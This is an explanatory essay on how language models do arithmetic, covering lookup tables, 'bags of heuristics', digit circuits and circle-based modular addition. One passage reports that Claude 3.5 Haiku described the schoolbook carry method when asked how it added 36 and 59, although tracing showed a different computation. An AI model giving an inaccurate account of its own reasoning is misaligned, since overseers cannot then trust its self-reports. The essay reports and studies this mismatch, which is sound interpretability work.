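# Bags of heuristics and composed intermediate states in neural networks

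## What is the difference between looking an answer up and working it out?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the insides of trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts over many examples, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. In tasks such as addition, researchers have often found many small rules working side by side rather than one method carried out step by step. Each rule is a *heuristic*, which responds to a partial pattern in the input and favours the answers compatible with that pattern. A *bag of heuristics* is a set of these rules whose separate contributions add up to an answer, with no fixed order among them. Networks also sometimes compute a partial result and then use it, as a person does with pencil and paper.

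These findings matter to philosophers of mind because of an older worry about machines that only retrieve answers. A *lookup table* pairs each possible input with its output, so it retrieves stored answers without working them out. Few philosophers would say that such a table thinks, however good its answers. A bag of heuristics is a much less clear case, because it might be a lookup table spread over many parts or something better. Addition illustrates the difficulty.

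### Three machines that add

Imagine three machines that add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They never make a mistake, so they always give the same answer. Suppose each one has to add 36 and 59.

The table has 100 rows and 100 columns, and someone has filled in all 10,000 cells beforehand. To add 36 and 59, the machine goes to row 36, column 59, and prints the number there, 95. The neighbouring cell, for 36 + 60, holds 96, but the two entries are independent, so a misprint in one would not affect the other.

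The schoolbook adder works through the columns from the right. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1. Then it adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, and prints 95. The carry is an *intermediate state*, an internal condition that holds a partial result between input and output. It is also *composed*, because the machine builds it from an earlier result (the 15) and uses it in a later step. If someone sets the carry to 0 after the first column, the machine prints 85.

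The rule machine has 500 rules and a scoreboard with a line for every possible sum from 0 to 198. A hundred of the rules deal with last digits. One of them applies whenever the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it adds a point to every sum that ends in 5. The other 400 deal with rough size. The numbers from 0 to 99 fall into twenty blocks of five, and each pair of blocks has its own rule. Since 36 is in 35–39 and 59 is in 55–59, their sum must lie between 90 and 98, and the rule for that pair adds a point to each of those nine sums. Now 95 has two points, and no other sum has more than one.

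This works for every pair. If the two blocks start at 5i and 5j, the sum lies in the range from 5(i + j) to 5(i + j) + 8. No two of these nine consecutive numbers have the same last digit, so exactly one sum gets both points. The design is invented for illustration, but language models do arithmetic with messier rules of the same general sort.

The rule machine needs only a twentieth as many entries as the table because it reuses each rule. A last-digit rule serves 100 pairs of numbers and a size rule serves 25. The rule machine also breaks differently. Without the last-digit rule, 36 + 59 ends in a tie between the nine sums from 90 to 98. Without the size rule, the tie is between the twenty sums from 5 to 195 that end in 5. When all three machines work, though, nobody who only types in additions and reads the answers could tell them apart.

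### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known philosophical argument that it matters whether a system looks an answer up or works it out. Block was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. He first restated the test as a definition of intelligence: the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

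Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up its replies in a list of stored conversations. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Suppose a very large team lists every one in which at least one party makes sense throughout, and stores the list in the machine. The judge types sentence A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds a conversation that begins A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence. The machine will respond sensibly to anything the judge types, so it meets the definition, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, it does so because a programmer thought of that pun for that conversation.

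Under the resulting doctrine, which Block calls *psychologism*, whether behaviour is intelligent "depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it". The doctrine allows that two systems could behave identically whatever they were asked, even though only one of them thinks. A judge therefore could not tell them apart by asking harder questions. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) used Block's argument to object to defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost any cognitive task a human can do.

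An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block roughly estimates that it would need to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, puts one version of the table at about 10^17,500 entries. Block replies that logical possibility is enough, because the definition was supposed to capture what the concept of intelligence amounts to. That reply seems right, but the table's size does show that any real system that converses well must be doing something other than consulting an exhaustive list. The same argument doesn't rule out lookup for two-digit addition, where the exhaustive list has only 10,000 entries.

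Block also rejects the complaint that psychologism is chauvinistic, since it doesn't require a machine to process information the way humans do. Martians who behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms would still be intelligent. Psychologism only requires that at least one kind of processing fails to count as intelligent. According to Block, the conversation machine lacks a certain "richness", which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Block wishes to be able to say more about this richness, and the missing detail is what we would need to judge bags of heuristics.

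McDermott concedes that almost everyone who hears the argument accepts it, but he attacks it anyway. If a program could have mental states, automatic program-transformation rules could turn it into a giant table without a team of writers. The table would then be an optimised version of the program, so McDermott thinks we should grant it whatever mental states we granted the original. A small version of this table can be made by running the schoolbook adder on all 10,000 pairs and storing the results. The new table doesn't seem to carry. The carrying happened while the cells were being filled, and the finished table contains no carry that one could set to 0 to turn 95 into 85. McDermott's point does weaken the idea that the machine's intelligence really belongs to its programmers. But Block had already said in a note that a conversation machine produced by cosmic accident would be just as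 unintelligent, because its processing is so elementary.

### Machines that look up only some things

Both of the other adding machines contain some lookup. The schoolbook adder needs sums like 6 + 9 = 15, which most people recall from a memorised table of single-digit sums. The rule machine's last-digit rules amount to a table with 100 entries. Block's view of such mixed cases depends on the mixture.

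In the 1981 paper, Block considers a hybrid meant to save memory, made of "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks". The trees are branching versions of the stored conversations. The tricks come from ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If a message contained "father", ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. Block thinks tricks like these could shrink the machine without making it any smarter. Reducing a machine's reliance on lookup therefore doesn't in itself make it more intelligent.

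McDermott thinks this moves too fast. In his example, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. An exhaustive table needs a separate branch for each possible name, while a program that stores the name in a memory slot and reads it back needs only one. This could be called a trick, but it is also ordinary programming, and the stored name is an intermediate state in the sense defined above. McDermott seems right that not all devices of this kind are cheating. Block does not say how many of them, or what arrangement of them, would amount to thinking.

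In a later textbook chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block is more accepting of lookup. Block imagines someone asking how we know that we are not bags of tricks, and answers that perhaps we are in a sense, though not in the sense that makes the conversation machine stupid. The chapter explains a mind by dividing it into simpler and simpler parts until only mechanical ones remain. Part of understanding language, for instance, might be a component that compares each incoming word with a stored dictionary until it finds a match. The simplest parts are what Block calls primitive processors, such as the logic gate that produces the carry in an adding circuit. Input and output are all that matter for these processors, but not for the larger components built from them. For example, two multipliers can give identical answers, but Block counts them as computationally different if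 one works directly in decimal and the other converts to binary and back.

On this view, finding a lookup table inside a system is little evidence that the system looks its answers up, since every system is ultimately made of parts that could be replaced by tables. Whether it looks an answer up or works it out depends on how those parts are arranged.

### States that affect one another

One proposal is that thought requires internal states that causally affect one another. Block comes close to this early in the 1981 paper, where he calls it plausible that intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and similar states that change in certain ways because of sensory input and changes in each other. The proposal fits functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the doctrine that the role a mental state plays in its system determines what kind of mental state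 it is.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, use the idea to explain what is wrong with Block's machine. They argue that later thoughts have to come from earlier ones in the right way. If a brain scientist's probe plants the crucial step of a proof in your head, the proof doesn't show that you are intelligent. In a lookup tree, the earlier part of the conversation determines only which branch is active, and the content of that branch was there from the start. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to a separate recipe for the sauce.

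The table of sums fails this requirement and the schoolbook adder meets it, at least in miniature, since the result of one column changes what happens in the next. (Nobody thinks the adder has a mind. Having states that interact is supposed to be necessary for thought, and it would be a very weak theory that made it sufficient.)

The rule machine is the hard case because it does have intermediate states. "Ends in 5" and "between 90 and 98" are both partial results, and the answer depends on both. But neither affects the other, and they are combined only when their points are added up. Removing the size rule doesn't change the points the last-digit rule gives, and running the rules in the opposite order changes nothing.

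As it stands, the proposal leaves open whether the internal states must change one another on the way to the answer or only affect it jointly, and both readings have problems. If a joint effect is enough, the rule machine could qualify, because the scoreboard is arguably an internal state too and both rules act on it. But a table in which one mechanism selects the row and another selects the column would also qualify. If the states must change one another, the rule machine fails along with the table, even though it contains no stored answer to 36 + 59 and its rules cover hundreds of cases.

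If some rules could read the scoreboard before adding their own points, one rule's contribution could alter another's, and the bag would start to contain chains of steps. This complication matters a good deal for real networks.

### What a language model has inside

The design of language models permits this. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest treating the idea that such a model is merely a real version of Block's machine as a null hypothesis, which they think evidence can refute. But they also point out that neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of randomly labelled examples, so good performance alone isn't enough to refute it. We have to examine what happens inside the model, and we need a few terms to describe that.

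A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It reads numbers as tokens too, but not always consistently. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took 940 as one token but split 941 into 9 and 41. Most language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of *layers*. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, *attention heads* bring in information from other positions, while *MLP neurons* process each position separately. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both heads and neurons as components that each add their own update to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each possible next token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. One run from input to output is called a *forward pass* and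 produces one token.

The residual stream is much like the rule machine's scoreboard because contributions to it are added together, but later layers also read what earlier layers have written. A transformer could therefore add numbers with independent rules, a chain of steps, or some of each, and we can't tell which from the design alone.

Researchers have several ways to find out whether a network looks an answer up or works it out. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a quantity, such as a carry, from the network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Ablation* means switching off a part of the network, or replacing its activity with an average, to see what changes. Ablation can help identify a *circuit*, the subset of parts that accounts for the network's behaviour on a task. For example, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through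 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identifies a circuit made up of six of the sixteen attention heads in a particle-physics model.

*Activation patching* copies internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another, to see what that activity controls. Millière and Buckner explain in a companion paper that interventions like this can settle disputes about causes, which descriptions of a model as "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication" cannot do. However, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results depend on which pair of prompts the researcher chooses, how large a part they copy and how they measure the effect.

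Patching can distinguish the three adding machines. We run each machine on 42 + 11, save some of its internal activity, and copy that into a run on 36 + 59. In the schoolbook adder, we copy the total of the units column, which is 3. The machine writes 3, carries nothing, and prints 83. In the rule machine, we copy the points from the last-digit rule, which now go to sums ending in 3. The size rule still favours 90 to 98, so the machine prints 93. In the table, the only thing we can copy is the content of the cell it found, so it prints 53.

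## How does a language model answer 226 − 68?

Llama 3 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, can complete the text "226 − 68 =" with 158 in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the model's internals to find out how it does this. They concluded that it relies on a bag of heuristics, rather than on a general procedure such as column subtraction or on answers memorised from its training data.

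The researchers examined four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four are small or old by current standards, and most of the detailed results come from Llama 3 8B. Every prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator (+, −, × or ÷), a second number and an equals sign. The researchers chose problems whose answers were also single tokens, which in Llama 3 covers numbers up to about 1,000. The model therefore had to produce the whole answer at once rather than digit by digit.

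### Finding the parts that matter

Nikankin and colleagues located the circuit by activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one attention head or one whole MLP layer with its activity from another prompt, such as 21 + 17. The head or layer mattered if the replacement made 158 less likely or 38 more likely. They did this for every head and layer at every token position and averaged the effects over many prompts.

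The results suggest the following sequence. The first MLP layer adds information to each number separately. For example, one of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy information to the position of the equals sign, one from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number. Each head copies information about only one token, so the model doesn't seem to combine the two numbers until the equals sign. There, the MLP layers in the second half of the model process the combined information and produce the answer.

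Probing for the answer at each layer and position supported this picture. The probes were accurate only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

To check that they had found the right parts, they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over all the arithmetic prompts. They then divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token. If this ratio is c for the circuit alone, m for the whole model and e for a model with every component averaged out, the circuit's *faithfulness* is (c − e)/(m − e). It averaged 0.96 across the four operators. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six attention heads, while multiplication needed 20 and still had the lowest score, 0.90. Because faithfulness measures logits, a score of 0.96 doesn't mean the circuit alone gets 96% of the answers right.

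Most neurons in the later MLP layers didn't matter much either. The researchers patched neurons one at a time and found that 200 per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so at this level of detail the researchers treated the four operations as four separate circuits.

### Neurons as keys and values

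To interpret these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues borrowed an idea from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer.) On this reading, every neuron has a key and a value. The key is a list of numbers that the layer compares with the residual stream, and the better the match, the more active the neuron becomes. The value is a list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the neurons' activities and v₁, v₂ and so on are their values, the layer's output is

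a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Researchers can convert a single neuron's value into logits, as the model does with the whole residual stream, to see which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer language model trained on ordinary English text. They picked 160 neurons at random, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers usually involved wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often involved a topic, such as television shows.

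The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, a neuron's value most favoured the actual next word of its top passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but low. Single neurons also didn't usually determine a layer's top token. A typical passage activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of them.

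Nikankin and colleagues guessed that in arithmetic the keys would match numerical patterns and the values would favour plausible answers. Many neurons fit this description. One in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Another, in layer 29, is active when a subtraction's result is a multiple of 8, and its value most favours 192, 384, 288 and 576.

They call these *direct heuristics* because the neuron's activity depends on both numbers and its value favours the matching results. An *indirect heuristic* depends on only one of the numbers, and its value often doesn't favour any sensible results. For instance, one neuron in layer 16 responds to an 8 in a particular place of the number being subtracted, but the tokens its value favours most include 369, 271 and 761. The researchers think that such neurons write features for later layers to use. If so, order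 would matter more than the word "bag" suggests, because later heuristics could use what earlier ones wrote. However, the researchers didn't trace which later neurons use which features.

### Adding up the rules

Three rules are enough to show how a bag of direct heuristics could answer 226 − 68. They are only illustrative, though the first resembles the layer-24 neuron:

- The result is between 150 and 180.
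- The result ends in 8.
- The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

Suppose that each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it. The rules for the range and the last digit leave 158, 168 and 178 tied. The remainder rule breaks the tie, because dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2 for 158, 0 for 168 and 1 for 178.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Total added |
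|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Numbers that end in 8 and leave a remainder of 2 are 30 apart (128, 158, 188), so only one of them falls in the range. Unlike the schoolbook method, this process never borrows from the tens column.

The token 158 comes out as the most likely answer, but only by a small margin. Of the numbers from 0 to 999, 44 others fit two of the three rules, and adding 1 to a token's logit makes it only about 2.7 times as likely. If all the numbers started with equal logits, 158 would get about 1% of the probability, which is more than any other number but still a small share. If each rule added 5 instead of 1, it would get about 76%. A real model can build a large lead by combining many small contributions.

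A neuron that is active only for results between 150 and 180 must already receive some information about the difference between the two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues describe which problems activate each neuron, but not how it becomes sensitive to the result. Later work on addition, covered in the next section, looks for a shared calculation that could supply this information.

### Do the rules do the work?

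Nikankin and colleagues examined the neurons' activity and defined five families of rules: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, identical operands (as in 68 − 68) and, for division only, small sets of unrelated results. They then used an automatic procedure to match neurons to rules. If a rule covers 1,000 problems, for example, the procedure takes the 1,000 problems that activate the neuron most strongly and counts how many fit the rule. For direct heuristics, it also considers how much the neuron's value favours the right answer. They treat the neuron as implementing the rule if at least 60% of the problems fit.

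By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator (200 in each of 16 layers) implement at least one rule. The standard is fairly loose, since it allows up to 40% exceptions and tests each neuron against many rules. Even an accurate label wouldn't show that the model's answers depend on the neuron's behavior, so the researchers also ran two ablation experiments.

In one experiment, researchers switched off all the neurons for a single rule and compared 100 problems that fit the rule with 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell more on the problems that fit, but the average drop there was only 29 percentage points, from 95%. They explain that neurons often miss some of the problems their rule covers, and that several rules support each answer, so the others can partly make up for the loss of one.

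In the other experiment, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to each problem and switched off the neurons that best fit those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. This is the stronger evidence, because the researchers could correctly predict from the labels which neurons a particular answer would depend on. But it doesn't show that the rules work independently, because switching off these neurons would also break a step-by-step procedure that used them.

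The model's mistakes provide another test. Llama 3 8B got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. In a comparison of 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, the problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit. The errors therefore don't seem to come from having too few rules. Weaker support for the right answer is at best a partial explanation, because the difference and the sample were both small.

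### How the rules develop in training

Training might replace an earlier method with a bag of heuristics, or later replace the heuristics with a better method. To look for such a change, Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from throughout its training. They examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

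The final set of rules appeared gradually during training. At each stage, the neurons that already had their final roles accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues conclude on their project page that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely.

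That seems reasonable for Pythia, but Pythia is bad at arithmetic. The fully trained model gets 30% of additions right and only 4% of subtractions. It gets 75% of divisions right, largely because half of the division problems have the answer 0. Results from a model that never became good at arithmetic are weak evidence about whether better models switch methods during training.

### Models that read one digit at a time

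Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. People chose the families of rules, so the analysis may impose human categories on the network and miss others that it uses. All four models also process numbers like 226 as single tokens, while the schoolbook method needs separate digits. A model that receives digits separately might have learned something closer to the schoolbook method.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that even models with multi-digit tokens partly process digits separately. In Llama 3 8B, they looked for neurons whose activity distinguished between sums in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then copied the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. The intended answer was 573, with only the last digit changed. Across 200 pairs of additions, patches like this produced exactly the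 intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

Copying units activity from another problem usually changed the units digit without carrying a 1 to the tens digit. When the researchers copied it from 347 + 415 = 762, which involves a carry, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. Some other part of the model probably handles carrying.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics are partly fragments of these digit circuits. A neuron for even results belonged to the units group, for example, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They call this evidence preliminary. Their groups are also broad, together containing an average of about 60% of the neurons in each layer they studied in Llama 3 8B.

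They also tested Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a group for the tens that shrank sharply after a few layers, and none for the units. At that point the model needs only the hundreds digit and a rough idea of whether the tens will carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models writing numbers from left to right look only one digit ahead in this way. So splitting numbers up differently changes what a model computes in one forward pass, but it doesn't necessarily lead to the schoolbook method, which starts from the right.

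### Changing one digit on purpose

Ablation shows that a model needs certain neurons, but disrupting a model's arithmetic is easier than controlling its answers. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to make Llama 3 8B give a particular wrong answer, such as 137 for 120 + 16. They first identified the 320 neurons with the largest effects on arithmetic. Switching these off cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while switching off 320 random neurons made no difference.

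They then trained a simple classifier to predict each digit of the answer from the activity of the 320 neurons, and used its weights to rank the neurons by their importance for each digit. To change a final 6 to a 7, they switched off the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 for 7 to their average activity on problems whose answers end in 7. This kind of change worked 81.4% of the time for the ones digit and 68.1% for the tens, but only 39.0% for the hundreds, even with 100 neurons. The method also corrected 213 of 388 wrong ones digits, although the researchers had to supply the right digit.

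These results are good evidence that the neurons help to determine specific features of the answer, but they fit less well with the idea that each neuron follows one simple rule. When Du and colleagues applied the original matching procedure to their digit rules, it labelled only 66 of the 320 neurons. The earlier figure of 91% allowed many more kinds of rule, so the two results are compatible, but the lower figure suggests that neurons can carry usable information about a digit without being most active for it. Success rates also varied widely. Changing a final 0 to a 1 worked 98.6% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. In other settings, changes to the ones digit worked on average 61.4% of the time for subtraction, 49.4% in a smaller Llama model and 42.3% in Llama 3 70B.

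### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

The original experiments used bare sums, and a model might use different neurons for a word problem. In July 2026, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* with three Llama 3 models. They wrote the same problems as symbols, as Python code and in words. The format affected performance. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of the multiplications as code, 75% as symbols and 65% in words.

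They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found a small group that was important in all three. For addition and subtraction, they considered about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, and keeping only the shared ones in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Removing the shared neurons hurt performance far more than removing random ones.

For problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, the researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This fixed over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons fixed almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from different activity in the same circuit, not from a different circuit.

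The transfer result may come from copying the right answer itself, because the successful run has already computed it and these neurons write it into the residual stream. That would still show that the formats share a final stage, but the original mistake could have come earlier, such as when the model extracted the numbers from the text. The neurons' roles also matched only partly. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, though most had some in common.

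### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (June 2026) extends the idea beyond basic arithmetic. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues asked Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. One way to answer is to convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them. Another is to weigh the much larger number in 110 cm against the much larger unit in 1.2 m.

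The models were less accurate when the quantities were close. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but between 75% and 79% when they were within a factor of about 1.6. For these close cases, the researchers tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer each answer. They measured the predictions with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For one Qwen3 model, predictions based on rough versions of the number and unit cues scored about 0.75, while those based on the true difference between the quantities scored 0.022.

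They also intervened on the models by finding parts of the internal activity that tracked the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and copying these between runs. The model's choice then matched the predicted one 89.1% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The alternatives they tried, including one that represented both quantities on a common scale, scored 77.7–80.8%.

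The intervention result supports the view that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units before combining the two. It doesn't show that the comparison is approximate, because adding the exact number difference to the exact unit difference on a logarithmic scale also gives the right answer every time. The evidence for approximation comes from the close calls, where the exact differences predicted the model's preferences much worse than the rough cues did (0.063 against about 0.75). Sasaki and colleagues don't rule out that the models also do some exact computation. Unlike Nikankin and colleagues, they define a heuristic as any cue that would sometimes give the wrong answer if used alone, whether or not a particular neuron responds to it.

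These results concern models that answer immediately. Sasaki and colleagues also looked at some answers from a Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning first, and found that it often converted the units explicitly. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and then chose the second.

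## Is there one calculation beneath the many rules?

Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found might depend on the same earlier step. Researchers have since looked for such a step when models add numbers, and found a calculation that several kinds of rule could share. In this calculation, the model represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by rotating around those circles.

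### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for its MLP layers made of 30 million *features*. Features are artificial neurons that are each active on few inputs and often track something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. The researchers then estimated how strongly each feature active on a given prompt affected the other features and the answer.

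They found two main paths for computing 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into one for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds into one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, which feeds into one for sums that end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so the estimate's error of three doesn't change the answer.

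The rule machine in the opening section added the same two numbers in nearly this way, but the rules in Claude form chains. The middle features, which Lindsey and colleagues call *lookup table features*, feed into the features for the sum, which feed into the final answer.

There is a mathematical reason for the middle step. Suppose that a neuron receives separate information about two numbers, adds it up, and is active when the total f is above zero. Then

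f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. A neuron for sums of exactly 5 would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. The same problem affects a neuron for a narrow range of results, such as 150 to 180. Neurons of this simple kind can't work out such a rule directly from the two numbers, so something has to come in between.

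To test the two paths, the researchers reversed the activity of groups of features. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 fit this pattern less well, giving 91 where 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Reversing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers, which is similar to how the rule machine fails without its last-digit rule.

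The same lookup feature was active in texts that contain no explicit sums. One was a list of academic references that included an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for a 9 and a 9, Claude predicted 1998. A table of whole questions and answers would need separate entries for the sum and the reference, but Claude uses the same small piece of arithmetic for both.

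Claude can also use a result without giving it as the answer. When it completes (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 favour the answer 9 by default. Together with features that respond to the form of the expression, they also feed into a multiplication of 9 by 3 to get 27. Lindsey and colleagues call this example suggestive, and they are also cautious about the method. The replacement features only approximate the original model, and the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

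### A mistaken explanation

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, saying it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced how the model had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason for the mismatch. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it learns to do arithmetic "in its head" without that guidance. Nothing in training forces its explanation to match its method. This single example is enough to show that we can't find out how a model adds by asking it.

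### Adding on a circle

A number's last digit can be drawn as a position on a circle with ten marks, and its rough size as a position on a much larger circle. Claude's two paths might therefore perform the same operation on different circles. Researchers first worked out this operation in much smaller networks that did only *modular addition*, or addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. In general, adding a and b modulo n gives the remainder after dividing a + b by n.

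In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer transformer that added pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113. (Grokking is a network's sudden improvement on new problems long after it has memorised its training examples.) They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually solved nearly all the others.

The network gives each number an angle. Take a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a sits at the angle wa on a circle, and the network represents this position by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b. It then adds the two angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

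cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and MLP neurons carry out these steps approximately. If a + b is more than 113, the point goes past its starting position, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder.

Finally, the network compares the result with the position of every candidate answer c. The comparison gives cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for any other. The network does this on several circles, each with its own frequency, and adds up the results:

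score(c) = cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + …

The main network in the study used five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. With k = 14, adding 8 to a number moves it 14 × 8 = 112 steps around a circle of 113, one step short of a full turn. A candidate that is 8 too high therefore scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. On the other four circles, this candidate scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer's is 5.

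Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works like this. Scores of this form accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

This network partly resembles both the schoolbook adder and the rule machine. On each circle, it follows the same steps for every pair of numbers. It builds the position of a + b from the positions of a and b, then uses it to score the candidates, so that position is a composed intermediate state. But the circles run in parallel, like the rules in a bag of heuristics.

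### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Some networks use circles without adding angles this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with n = 59 and called the method described above the *clock*. When they prevented the attention heads from responding to the input, the network learned a different method, which they called the *pizza*.

The pizza method takes the point halfway between a and b, which lies inside the circle, as toppings lie all over a pizza. For any given answer, all these midpoints fall on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line. The score on each circle becomes

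|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the pairs add up to 8 and 10.

Having several circles also helps with this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

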